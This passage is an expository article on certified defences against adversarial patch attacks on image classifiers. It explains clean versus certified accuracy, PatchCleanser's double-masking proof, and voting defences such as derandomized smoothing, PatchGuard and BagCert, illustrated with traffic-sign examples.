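# The cost of certified guarantees: why certified accuracy can fall far below clean accuracy

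## What a certified defence promises, and the two accuracies it reports

A certified defence protects a machine-learning model and comes with a mathematical proof that, for certain inputs, no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer. Because the proof covers only some inputs, researchers report two accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs the model labels correctly, and certified accuracy is the lower share for which the label is also proven to stay correct under attack. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, tested their defence on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. It labelled 83.9% of the unattacked images correctly, a large advance at the time over the best earlier certified defences, which managed only about 55%. For 62.1% of the images, they could also prove that the label would stay correct if an attacker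 placed a square patch with any content over 2% of the pixels, anywhere in the picture. Another 21.8% of the images had a correct label but no proof.

### The patch and the attacker

An image classifier is a function that takes a grid of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "speed limit 80". Training fits the function to labelled examples, but good performance on those is weak evidence that it will correctly classify images built to mislead it. One way to build such an image is to add an adversarial patch, a bounded region in which the attacker may set every pixel freely, at a place the defender does not know. On a real object, the patch would be a printed sticker. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) shows a patch 5 pixels wide, on an image 32 pixels wide, that makes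 an undefended network read a speed limit of 100 as 120.

Much of the older research on adversarial attacks assumed an attacker who changes every pixel in the image by a tiny amount. An attacker with a sticker can change only a few pixels, but in any way they like.

The threat model states the limits on the attacker under which a guarantee holds. For patch attacks, the usual threat model lets the attacker place one square patch, up to a known size, anywhere in the image and with any content, but not change any other pixels. It also assumes the attacker knows everything about the defence, including the model's internal parameters. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend this assumption with the principle from cryptography that a defender cannot reasonably expect the workings of a security mechanism to stay secret.

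In symbols, let x be the clean image, and let r be a grid of the same size with 0 at every pixel inside the patch and 1 everywhere else. Let R be the set of all such grids that the limits permit. The images an attacker can produce from x are then

A(x) = { r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′ : r in R, x′ any image },

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the original outside the patch and the second fills the patch with whatever the attacker likes. The clean image x belongs to A(x) too, because the attacker may fill the patch with what was there already.

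This set is too large to check one member at a time, so a proof has to cover all of it at once. ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, on which a 2% patch is about 32 pixels wide. Such a patch has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions, and in 8-bit colour it can have roughly 10 to the power 7,398 different contents at each one.

A guarantee against a square patch also covers any smaller or irregular patch that fits inside the square. It does not cover two separate patches, a long strip of the same area that extends beyond the square, or a patch larger than the defender assumed. Xiang and colleagues list the need to estimate the patch size among their method's limitations. The 62.1% figure therefore means little without its threat model. A proof cannot establish whether a real attacker would stay within the limits the threat model assumes.

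### Why passing known attacks is weak evidence

When a defence is judged by its accuracy under attack, the result depends heavily on the attack. Pixel values tend to change abruptly inside adversarial patches, so one early patch defence, Local Gradient Smoothing, smoothed regions with abrupt changes before classification. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) ran a standard attack against it with a patch of 42 by 42 pixels and measured 78% accuracy. When they built the smoothing step into the attack, so that it searched for patches that would still work after smoothing, accuracy fell to 14%. Both tests used the same defence and allowed the patch only in a corner of the image.

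The second of these is an adaptive attack, meaning it was designed with full knowledge of the defence. Adaptive attacks have long succeeded outside the patch setting too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers evaded ten proposed detection methods, then seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference, then thirteen more published between 2018 and 2020.

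Carlini and colleagues explain that robustness is hard to demonstrate because it is a negative goal. The defender has to show that no attack works, and a finite series of failed attacks cannot show that. In their example, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random and needs only one that works.

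Some uncertified defences do hold up better than this history suggests. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven patch defences for systems that locate and name objects in a picture. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed some of the uncertified defences, but one, PAD, was largely unaffected. PAD and several others also beat the two certified defences in the benchmark on the one attack used to compare them. This counts against certification for anyone who expects only familiar attacks. But Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to a complex internal model that makes an adaptive attack hard to optimise, and the seven defences broken in 2018 had also relied on making the attacker's optimisation difficult. PAD may be different, but testing cannot establish that, which is why a proof is desirable.

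### What the two accuracies count

A certificate is a proof, for one particular input, that no attack within the threat model changes the output. If D is the defended model, meaning the classifier together with the defence around it, then a certificate for x establishes that

D(x′) = D(x) for every x′ in A(x).

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, define certificates in essentially this form, and it contains no mention of the true label. A model can be immovably wrong. Evaluations of patch defences therefore bring in the true label, y, and count an image only if the answer is provably stable *and* right. This gives three quantities:

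- **Clean accuracy** is the share of unattacked test images classified correctly. For the defended model, these are the images with D(x) = y.
- **Certified accuracy** is the share of test images with a proof that D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).
- **The certification gap** is the defended model's clean accuracy minus its certified accuracy, in percentage points.

Because x itself belongs to A(x), every image that counts towards certified accuracy also counts towards the defended model's clean accuracy. The gap between the two is the share of images that the defended model gets right without a proof, so it can never be negative.

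Clean accuracy can refer to the classifier alone or to the classifier with the defence installed. The classifier behind PatchCleanser's headline figures scored 84.8% on ImageNet without the defence and 83.9% with it, so the defence lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 0.9 points. This drop is different from the 21.8-point gap between clean and certified accuracy, and a seller could quote only the smaller figure without saying anything false.

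What a buyer would most like to know is a third accuracy, the share of test images that the defended model gets right whatever a permitted attacker does. This worst-case accuracy is usually impossible to compute, but the measurable figures trap it from both sides:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under any one permitted attack.

Testing with attacks gives the upper bound, which can be loose, as Chiang and colleagues showed when a better attack lowered it from 78% to 14%. Certified accuracy is the lower bound. Better attacks cannot reduce it, because the proof covers every attack in the threat model, including those nobody has thought of. Xiang and colleagues therefore saw no need to run adaptive attacks. Their certified accuracy of 62.1% means that at least that share of the test images would be classified correctly against the strongest permitted attacker, even with a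 patch chosen separately for each image.

The bound applies to the test images. For a deployed system it is an estimate, and only to the extent that the images in use resemble the test images. Lorenz and colleagues stress that an adversary may cause the difference. Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee the answer for an individual image in deployment, because their check needs the true label. An image in deployment may also contain a patch before any check begins, a problem that Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, treat as needing a new kind of defence.

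### Ten road signs

Suppose a tester gives a defended sign reader ten photographs of road signs. It reads nine correctly, and the tester obtains a proof for six of those nine. Clean accuracy is 90%, certified accuracy is 60%, and the gap is 30 percentage points.

The sign reader classifies the six certified signs correctly now and would still do so under every patch the threat model permits. The tester doesn't know whether it would be correct under a patch outside those limits.

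The sign that the reader gets wrong even without an attack counts as a failure in all three accuracies. Some patch might happen to correct the answer, but the attacker doesn't have to use it.

That leaves three signs that the reader gets right but that have no proof. For each one, the tester does not know whether a permitted patch could make the answer wrong, so worst-case accuracy could be 60, 70, 80 or 90%. If a search finds such a patch for one of the three, worst-case accuracy is at most 80%. If a week of searching finds none for a sign, that sign is still unproved. A sharper method of proof might certify it, which would raise certified accuracy to 70% without any change to the reader.

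We therefore can't conclude that an attacker can fool the reader on four signs out of ten. The same caution applies to PatchCleanser's figures. Out of every 1,000 test images, 621 had a certificate, 161 were classified wrongly even without an attack, and 218 were classified correctly but had no certificate, so we don't know whether an attack would succeed on them.

Unproved images are common because certifiers are designed to withhold a certificate from a safe image rather than grant one to a vulnerable image. In the terms Lorenz and colleagues use, a certifier is sound if it never certifies an input that an attack could change, and complete if it certifies every input that no attack could change. Soundness is essential, but most certifiers give up completeness because exact certification of a neural network is NP-complete, which in practice puts it out of reach for large models. PatchCleanser,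 for example, checks that the classifier still gives the right label when two masks hide parts of the image, for every pair of masks in a fixed set. A pair that hides the digits on a speed-limit sign will fail the check, but the attacker has only one small patch and may have no way to exploit that failure. The published algorithm marks such an image "possibly vulnerable" because the failed check does not prove that an attack would succeed.

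Certification can leave the worst-case accuracy very uncertain. In one of Saxena and colleagues' tests, PatchCleanser certified 4.8% of the road signs and still read 74.6% correctly under the patches they tried. Those patches targeted the undefended network, so an adaptive attack might well do more damage. The worst-case accuracy lies somewhere between the two numbers.

### Recovery, detection, abstention and fallback

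PatchCleanser offers certified recovery, which guarantees that the defence returns the right label even when the input is under attack. Certified detection is weaker, guaranteeing only that a harmful attack either fails or raises an alert. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines both formally. In its version of detection, the system still outputs a label when it raises an alert, but that label is not guaranteed to be right.

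A defence abstains when it withholds its answer because it has no certificate or because it raises an alert. A fallback, such as a person, a simpler model or a safe stop, then handles the input. PatchCleanser never abstains. It returns a label for every image and gives no warning when no proof would have been possible.

How much these distinctions matter depends on what the system can fall back on when the model fails. For example, a car that reads speed limits may meet an 80 sign with an adversarial sticker on it. If certified recovery covers that sign, the car reads 80 and drives on. With detection alone, the car may read 120 and raise an alert, and it then has to discard the reading and do something else. A Level 3 car can turn to its driver. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes such a car alerting its driver to resume driving when conditions exceed what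 the system can handle, and an unreadable sign could be handled the same way. Each alert would interrupt the driver and may slightly reduce their trust in the system.

A Level 4 car has no driver standing by and must bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", such as pulling over. If every alert ends that way, anyone with a sticker can stop the car without fooling it. Xiang and colleagues object to defences that only detect attacks because an attacker can force the model to abstain every time, which is serious when no human can take over. Lorenz and colleagues treat forced abstention itself as an attack on the system's availability.

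In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human, who can usually read a speed limit sign with a sticker on it.

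## The recovery condition in masking defences

A driver can read a speed limit sign with a sticker on it because enough of the sign is still visible. Masking defences rely on the same fact. They blank out part of the image and classify what is left. They repeat this with the blank area in different places, so that at least one of the classified images contains nothing the attacker drew, but the defender doesn't know which one.

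PatchCleanser masks the image twice, so it can certify an image only if the classifier classifies it correctly under every pair of masks. The images that PatchCleanser classifies correctly but that fail this test make up the 21.8-point gap between its clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

### Masks for every position of the patch

A mask is a square of blank pixels. As with patches, we can write a mask m as a grid with 0 inside the square and 1 everywhere else, so that x ⊙ m is the image x with the square blanked out. A set of masks M is a covering mask set if, for every patch the threat model permits, at least one mask in M hides the whole patch:

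for every r in R there is an m in M such that m[i, j] ≤ r[i, j] at every pixel (i, j).

The obvious covering set has one patch-sized mask for each of the 37,249 possible positions of a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image. PatchCleanser tests masks in pairs, so a single certificate would require about 694 million classifications.

Xiang and colleagues therefore use fewer and larger masks. To see how large they must be, consider a single row of pixels. Let the patch be p pixels wide and each mask w pixels wide, and let each mask start s pixels to the right of the one before it (s is called the stride). The leftmost mask covers pixels 0 to w − 1. A patch that sticks out of it on the right must start at pixel w − p + 1 or later. The next mask starts at pixel s, so it is sure to catch that patch only if s is at most w − p + 1. The smallest safe mask width is therefore

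w = p + s − 1.

To fit k masks along a side of n pixels, the stride has to be (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, this is 193/6, which rounds up to 33, and the masks are 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. They start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, the last shifted back to fit inside the image. Using the same six positions vertically gives 36 masks.

These masks are twice as wide as the patch and have four times its area. The patch covers 2% of the image, so one mask covers about 8%, and two masks that don't overlap cover about 16%. To defend against an attacker who can change 2% of the pixels, the classifier has to classify the image correctly wherever the two masks are placed, even when they hide about 16% of it. Using more masks per side would allow smaller masks but require more computation.

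The formula leaves no margin for a larger patch. If the patch is 33 pixels wide instead of 32 and starts at pixel 32, it ends at pixel 64. The leftmost mask ends at pixel 63 and the next one starts at pixel 33, so neither covers all of it. An attacker whose patch is just one pixel wider than assumed can therefore place it where the guarantee no longer applies.

### Two rounds of masking and three exits

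Given an image that may or may not contain a patch, PatchCleanser does the following:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks in turn and classifies the 36 results. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Call this the unanimous exit.
2. If they don't all agree, it notes the most common label, called the majority label. It then goes back to each mask that gave a different label. It keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classifies the results. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label. Call this the survivor exit, because a disagreeing label has survived the second round.
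3. If no disagreeing label survives, it returns the majority label. Call this the majority exit.

In the second round, one of the 36 added masks is the same as the mask already in place, so adding it leaves the image and its predicted label unchanged. If all 36 labels agree, they must therefore match the label predicted with that mask in the first round.

Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on an 80 speed-limit sign so that the classifier outputs 120. For about 95% of the possible sticker positions, only one of the 36 masks hides the whole sticker. With that mask, the classifier outputs 80. Suppose another mask hides half the sticker and the output is 60, while the other 34 masks leave it at 120. The majority label is then 120, which is wrong.

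In the second round, PatchCleanser tests the labels 80 and 60. The mask that gave 80 already covers the whole sticker, so the second masks only hide more of an ordinary sign. If the classifier still predicts 80 every time, PatchCleanser returns 80. The mask that gave 60 left part of the sticker visible. When one of the second masks hides the rest, the prediction changes to 80, and PatchCleanser discards 60 because the labels no longer agree.

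A simple vote after the first round would have failed, because the attacker can influence up to 35 of the 36 labels. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proposes a defence with only one round, which is much faster. Each possible patch is hidden by several masks, six in the main experiments. If the labels disagree and one label has exactly six votes, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

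CertMask reports higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser, but its four theorems cover only when a mask hides a patch and how many masks it takes to hide every possible patch a given number of times. None proves that the voting rule picks the right label, and it might not. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch give the right label, and a seventh, which leaves part of the patch visible, happens to give it too. The right label then has seven votes instead of six, and if the attacker's label has all the other votes, the defence returns the attacker's label. An attacker who knew the rule could search for a patch with this effect. Without a proof that rules this out, CertMask's figures aren't guaranteed in the way PatchCleanser's are.

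### Two-mask correctness and why it is enough

Let F be the undefended classifier, x a clean image and y its true label. F has two-mask correctness on x if

F(x ⊙ m ⊙ m′) = y for every m in M and every m′ in M.

The two masks may be the same, so two-mask correctness also requires F to classify x correctly under each single mask. Xiang and colleagues prove that if M is a covering mask set and F has two-mask correctness on x, then PatchCleanser returns y for every attacked version of x that the threat model allows.

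The condition involves no patches at all, only a finite list of clean images with parts blanked out. This works because an attacked image x′ differs from x only inside the patch. If a mask h hides the whole patch, the difference disappears:

x′ ⊙ h = x ⊙ h.

The defender can therefore test the classifier on the right-hand side to find out in advance how it will respond to the left-hand side, whatever the attacker later draws.

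For the proof, take any permitted x′. Because M is a covering set, it contains a mask h that hides the whole patch. PatchCleanser returns its label through one of the three exits, so it is enough to show that none can return a wrong label.

If the defence takes the unanimous exit, it returns y. One of the 36 first-round masks is h, and the classifier's label for x′ ⊙ h is its label for x ⊙ h, which is y, so if all 36 labels agree, they must agree on y. This step uses only the part of the condition where both masks are the same.

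For the survivor exit, suppose some mask m gave a wrong label in the first round. In the second round PatchCleanser adds every mask to m, including h. Because h covers the patch, x′ ⊙ m ⊙ h is identical to x ⊙ m ⊙ h. If the classifier labels that image y, at least one of the 36 labels is right, so they can't all agree on the wrong one. The attacker chooses where the patch goes, and therefore which mask is h, so the defender needs the classifier to be right for every pair of masks.

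The majority exit could return a wrong label only if the majority label were wrong. But h gave the right label in the first round, so h would then be one of the disagreeing masks, and PatchCleanser would have tested it in the second round. Every image in that test has the patch hidden, so by two-mask correctness all 36 labels would have been y. PatchCleanser would have returned y through the survivor exit and never reached the majority exit. (The published proof misnames the survivor exit at this point, but the argument is sound.)

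*MRCert* (Zhou et al.) states the theorem as a single implication. If every pair of masks gives the right label on the clean image, then on every attacked version at least one first mask gives the right label with every second mask. After an attack, the defender no longer knows which first mask this is and uses the second round of masking to find it.

Small changes to the procedure can break the proof. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the second round slightly differently, saying that PatchCleanser returns the majority label if more than one disagreeing case survives. An implementation that followed this literally, counting each mask as a case, would lose the guarantee. For about 5% of patch positions, two or more masks hide the whole patch. Each could survive with the right label,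 and the program would then return the majority label, which may be the attacker's. The certification test would not reveal the mistake, because it checks only the clean image and never runs the second round on an attacked one.

Other changes are safe. Xiang and colleagues describe an alternative called challenger masking, which compares two masks that gave different labels by applying both at once. If the resulting label matches the challenger's, the challenger replaces the current mask. Otherwise, the program eliminates the challenger. Under two-mask correctness, a mask that hides the patch is always kept, because the image with both masks always gets the right label.

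Challenger masking has the same certified accuracy as double masking and needs fewer classifications in the worst case. But its clean accuracy is lower, because it accepts a disagreeing label on weaker evidence. Its certification gap is therefore smaller only because it makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

The condition doesn't include the unmasked image, since PatchCleanser never classifies it. PatchCleanser can therefore certify an image that the undefended classifier gets wrong. *PatchCURE* (2023) generalises the method by splitting a network at a chosen layer and running double masking there. PatchCleanser is the special case that masks the image itself.

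### What it takes to pass every check

With 36 masks there are 36 × 36 = 1,296 ordered pairs, but the order of the masks does not affect the image. Saxena and colleagues therefore count 666 distinct checks, made up of 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks. If the classifier gets even one of these wrong, the image has no certificate.

Passing every check can be far harder than passing any one of them. If the classifier were right on each check 99% of the time and its errors were independent, its chance of passing all 666 checks would be 0.99 to the power 666, or about 0.1%. Under the same assumption, certifying 62.1% of images, as PatchCleanser did on ImageNet, would require the classifier to be right on each check about 99.93% of the time.

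Real errors are not independent, and the share of certified images depends heavily on how the errors are distributed across images. With 666 checks per image, a classifier that gets 99% of the checks right on 1,000 images makes 6,660 errors. If all the errors fall on the same ten images, the other 990 are certified. If they are spread evenly, each image has six or seven errors and none is certified. Getting 99% of the checks right can therefore mean a certified accuracy anywhere from 0 to 99%.

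Errors are likely to cluster, because all 666 checks use the same image and some images are much easier than others. A large object with many distinctive parts can still be recognisable when any 16% of the picture is hidden, so its image tends to pass every check. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects, and that it ranged across classes from 100% for hamsters to 4% for screens.

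The checks also resemble each other. Each mask appears in 36 of them, and neighbouring masks overlap by at least 31 of their 64 pixels. If the classifier fails when one mask hides a crucial detail, it will probably still fail when a second mask hides something else, or when the first mask moves slightly. Because failures cluster in this way, many more images pass than would if the checks were independent, but a single bad spot can cause many failed checks, each enough to deny the image a certificate.

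Saxena and colleagues took a small network with ordinary training and measured its error on traffic signs with one mask at each of the 36 positions. The error was about 3% with a mask at the border, but between 50% and 59% with any of the four masks over the centre, because those masks can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign. None of the 651 speed limit signs in the test had a certificate.

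Only 138 of the 666 checks involve any of those four masks. A sign could pass the other 528 and still have no certificate. The worst of the four masks limits certified accuracy to about 41%, since at least 59% of the signs fail with that mask in place. Measured certified accuracy was only 1.7%, because many of the signs that passed with that mask failed with another mask or pair of masks. This network read 93.8% of the clean signs correctly with the defence installed, so nearly all its correct answers had no certificate.

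If an object is small enough to fit under the patch, an attacker can cover it completely, and no defence could recover the label except by guessing from the background. If the object is too big for the patch but fits under one or two masks, the attacker can't cover it completely, but the certification test does. Saha and colleagues observe that an image can't be certified with a given mask set if the masks hide the object beyond recognition. They also found images that the classifier got wrong even though the masks left useful clues visible, and better training can correct some of these errors.

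### What a failed check does and does not imply

When one check fails, the proof can still hold for most patch positions. For a patch hidden by a mask h, the proof uses only the 36 checks that include h. If the only failed check is the one for masks a and b, the proof still holds for every patch that some other mask hides. At most 6% of possible positions are hidden only by a, b or both, so at least 94% remain safe. The image still loses its certificate, because the attacker chooses the position and may choose one of the 6%.

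For classifiers that name several objects in one picture, *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) gives a tighter bound on how many objects an attacker can affect by taking into account the patch positions at which each object's checks fail. If the checks for a car fail only for patches on the left and those for a pedestrian only for patches on the right, an attacker with a single patch can't exploit both failures.

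Even at a vulnerable position, the attacker has to find a patch that works. Suppose mask h hides the sticker on the 80 sign, but the classifier reads 60 when mask b is added. In the second round, 35 labels are 80 and one is 60, so PatchCleanser discards the correct reading because the labels don't all agree. If the sticker makes the classifier read 120 under most of the other masks, and no other disagreeing label passes its second-round check, PatchCleanser returns 120 through the majority exit. This attack needs both the failed check and a sticker that fools the classifier under most of the masks.

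The attacker has fewer options at the other two exits. In *CrossCert*, Zhou and colleagues prove, for a slightly modified PatchCleanser, that an attack can succeed there only with a wrong label that the classifier already gives the clean image under one or two of the masks. In the example, that label would be 60, not 120.

Two-mask correctness is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so an image can fail the condition even when no patch attack would succeed. For example, a contrived classifier might label an image "80" if at most 11% of its pixels are black, and "120" otherwise. The input photograph shows an 80 sign and has no black pixels, and the masks are black.

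A permitted patch can turn at most 2.0% of the photograph black, and one mask adds 8.2%. With at most 10.2% of the image black, the classifier answers "80" under all 36 first-round masks, whatever the attacker draws. Because these answers are unanimous, PatchCleanser returns "80". But any two different masks together cover at least 11.7% of the image, so the classifier answers "120" on all 630 checks that use two different masks. The photograph therefore fails 630 of its 666 checks, even though no permitted attack can change PatchCleanser's answer.

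Real networks can have a milder version of this classifier's weakness. Saha and colleagues point out that masks add long artificial edges to an image, which can influence the classifier in addition to the loss of whatever the masks hide. The certification test adds two full-sized masks to a clean image, whereas an attacked image in the first round has only one mask and a much smaller patch. A network that misclassifies images with two masks but correctly classifies those with one mask and a patch may be safer than its certified accuracy suggests.

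However, we cannot assume that most failed checks are harmless. For example, a photograph might contain two small 80 signs, far apart, and a classifier might output "80" if at least one is visible and "120" if neither is. If an attacker covers one sign with a patch, the other is still visible, so the classifier outputs "80" without any defence.

With PatchCleanser installed, at least one mask in the first round hides the remaining sign, and the classifier outputs "120". Adding another mask doesn't reveal either sign, so all 36 labels in the second round are "120", and PatchCleanser returns "120" through the survivor exit. The photograph failed the check in which two masks hide both signs, and here that failure corresponds to a real attack that works only because of the defence.

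Something similar may happen in practice. When Saxena and colleagues attacked a larger, ordinarily trained network, the network classified 76.6% of the signs correctly without PatchCleanser and 74.6% with it. They attribute the drop to the network's mistakes on masked images. On images without a certificate, PatchCleanser may be less accurate than the classifier it protects.

### Other shapes and several patches

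The proof requires only that at least one mask in the set hides everything the attacker has changed, so the patch does not have to be square. A defender worried about other shapes can add masks for them.

Xiang and colleagues considered an attacker who may use any rectangular patch covering up to 1% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, or at most 502 pixels. There are thousands of such shapes, but each fits inside at least one of six rectangles. A patch up to 5 pixels high fits inside a 5-by-224 rectangle. A patch 6 to 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so it fits inside a 12-by-83 rectangle. The other four rectangles cover taller patches. Covering all six requires more masks and therefore more checks. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against any such patch, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square.

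Certification is harder against several patches. To hide K patches in different parts of the image, the defender needs K masks at once, so each member of the covering set is a combination of K masks. PatchCleanser still has to apply two members of the set, one to hide the patches and another to test whether the first hid them. An image is therefore certified only if the classifier is right under every combination of 2K masks. *MRCert* gives the same count for two patches, where two masks are enough to detect an attack but recovery takes four.

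For two patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the attacker controls about 4% of the image and the four masks can hide about 33% of it. The number of distinct checks rises from 666 for one patch to about 67,000. When Xiang and colleagues allowed two patches of 1% of the image each instead of one patch of 2%, certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images fell from 63.2% to 45.8%.

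## The recovery condition in voting and bound-based defences

Voting defences classify many small pieces of the image separately and return the label with the most votes. A patch can affect only the pieces it touches, so the recovery condition is a minimum lead, large enough that the attacker can't overturn the result by changing those pieces' votes.

### Votes from narrow strips

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the version known as derandomized smoothing. This method blanks out all of the image except one vertical strip and classifies what remains. It then moves the strip one pixel to the right and repeats the process until it has one vote for every position. A strip that runs off the right edge continues at the left edge, so an image 224 pixels wide has 224 strips.

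Let the patch be p pixels wide and the strips b pixels wide. If the patch starts at column i, the first strip to touch it starts at column i − b + 1 and the last at column i + p − 1. The number of strips the patch can touch is therefore

Δ = p + b − 1.

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues) uses a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel strips for ImageNet, so the patch can affect Δ = 50 strips. At worst, all 50 voted for the leading label and the attacker switches them all to the runner-up. The leader loses 50 votes and the runner-up gains 50, so the leader needs a lead of about 100 votes to be safe, or 2Δ in general.

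The exact lead required depends on how the defence breaks ties. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of whichever label comes first in the list of classes. A lead of exactly 100 can shrink to a tie at worst, so it is enough against labels later in the list, but the leader needs 101 against earlier labels because they would win the tie. Salman and colleagues require a lead of more than 100 in every case, which is simpler and also safe.

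If only two labels receive votes, a lead of 100 out of 224 votes means 162 to 62. The leader needs far fewer votes when the rest are spread over many labels. For example, 110 votes, less than half of the total, are enough if no other label has more than 9.

Each extra pixel of patch width raises the required lead by two votes. A 96-pixel patch can touch 114 strips, so the required lead is 228. There are only 224 votes, so even an image on which every strip is classified correctly cannot be certified. A more precise counting method would not help, because the patch touches more than half the strips and the attacker might switch them all to the same wrong label. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this limit for two related voting defences, neither of which could certify any ImageNet image at that patch size.

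The patch's height doesn't appear in the formula, because the strips run from top to bottom. A 32-pixel square covers 2% of the image and touches 22% of the strips. A patch of the same width but as tall as the whole image would touch the same number of strips, so the same certificate covers it.

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested patches with an area of 24 pixels on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of images 32 pixels wide. Certified accuracy fell close to zero for short, wide patches of 24 by 1 and 12 by 2 pixels. With strips 4 pixels wide, the 24-by-1 patch touches 27 of the 32 strips, so the formula requires a lead of 54 votes when there are only 32. A 5-by-5 patch has one more pixel but touches only 8 strips. Vertical strips are therefore a poor choice if the attacker can use a wide sticker.

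The condition also does not guarantee that the votes are good. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, many strips are entirely black, and a classifier forced to name a digit will vote more or less arbitrarily on them. Levine and Feizi let the classifier abstain when no label scored highly enough, and their best certified accuracy rose from 22% to 53%. On CIFAR-10, where almost every strip contains something, abstaining made little difference.

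Salman and colleagues improved the votes by replacing a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with a vision transformer of similar size. The transformer divides the image into small squares and can leave out the blank ones. With the same strips and the same required lead, certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch rose from 18.3% to 31.6%.

### Small receptive fields

Running a network 224 times per image is slow. A convolutional network already computes a set of scores for each of many places in the image and then averages them, so in principle one run could supply all the votes. But the scores at each place can be influenced by a whole region of the image, called the receptive field. In a ResNet-50 this region is 483 pixels wide, which is wider than the image, so a small patch can influence most of the scores.

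Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, therefore use a network with receptive fields only 17 pixels wide. If the receptive fields are r pixels wide and d pixels apart, a patch of width p can affect a square block of scores with at most

(p + r − 1)/d, rounded up,

places along each side. This is the strip formula again, with the receptive field in place of the strip. For a 32-pixel patch, 17-pixel fields and a spacing of 8 pixels, the block is 6 places wide. A 224-pixel image has 26 × 26 = 676 places, and the patch can affect 36 of them, or about 5%.

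However, the scores in these places can be any size, so an attacker who makes 36 of them enormous can outweigh the other 640. Metzen and Yatsura's defence, BagCert, prevents this by converting every score to 0 or 1, so that each place has one vote for or against each label.

PatchGuard keeps the size of each positive score and sets negative scores to zero. Then, for each label, it deletes the 6-by-6 block with the highest total for that label and adds up the rest. Suppose a wrong label has a total of t outside the block that the patch can affect, and the attacker raises its total inside that block to e. The deleted block has the highest total, so its total is at least e. The label's final score is therefore at most t + e − e = t, however large the attacker makes e.

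The attacker can also reduce the right label's scores to zero throughout the affected block. PatchGuard then deletes the label's highest-scoring remaining block, so the right label can lose two blocks. An image gets a certificate if, for every position of the patch, the right label's remaining score still beats every wrong label's score. The loss of two blocks resembles the two masks in PatchCleanser's two-mask correctness.

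With PatchGuard, the defender has to choose the size of the deleted block in advance. Salman and colleagues point out that each PatchGuard model has zero certified accuracy against any patch too large for that block. With plain votes, the defender can check the same vote count against any patch size, and certified accuracy declines gradually as the patch grows.

### Counting only the votes in reach

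Requiring a lead of 2Δ assumes that every vote the patch can reach was originally for the leading class. Often some of those votes were already against it, and the attacker gains nothing by capturing them.

Suppose the right label has 150 of the 224 strip votes and its only rival has 74. The lead is 76, well short of the 100 needed for a certificate. But if the rival's votes are spread evenly across the image, any 50 neighbouring strips contain about 34 votes for the right label and 16 for the rival. The attacker can switch only the 34, which leaves the right label ahead by 116 to 108, so no patch can change the answer. If the rival's votes were bunched together, the attacker could place the patch where all 50 strips vote for the right label, and the rival would win by 124 to 100.

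BagCert's preferred condition makes this check at every position of the patch. It counts the right label's lead over each rival among the votes out of reach, and it requires that lead to be larger than the number of votes within reach:

(votes for y) − (votes for c), out of reach > number of votes in reach,

for every rival c and every patch position. With one rival and evenly spread votes, the right label now needs only 146 votes, where the simpler condition demanded 162.

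Metzen and Yatsura applied both conditions to the same trained models. The finer condition typically raised certified accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and on ImageNet it raised it from 18.9% to 22.9%. Clean accuracy did not change, and the extra checking took no noticeable time. Under the simpler condition, at least 4 points of the ImageNet model's gap between clean and certified accuracy therefore came from the proof rather than from vulnerability to attack.

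The finer condition is still pessimistic, because it counts the vote of every strip the patch can touch as lost. A 32-pixel patch can touch 50 strips, but only 14 of them lie wholly within its width, and even in those it covers only 32 of the 224 rows. At least 86% of every strip remains untouched, and the classifier may well still label it correctly.

When Metzen and Yatsura attacked their own models, the patch typically flipped scores near the middle of the affected region but was much less effective near its edge. The models with the highest certified accuracy were not always the most accurate under attack, where models with slightly larger receptive fields seemed to do better. This suggests that a small difference in certified accuracy is a poor reason to prefer one model over another, though it doesn't settle which models are more robust, because the attack may have missed better patches.

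### Intervals and exact verification

When an attacker changes every pixel slightly, no part of the image is clean, so hiding regions or counting untouched votes can't help. The defender has to bound how much small changes can alter the network's output.

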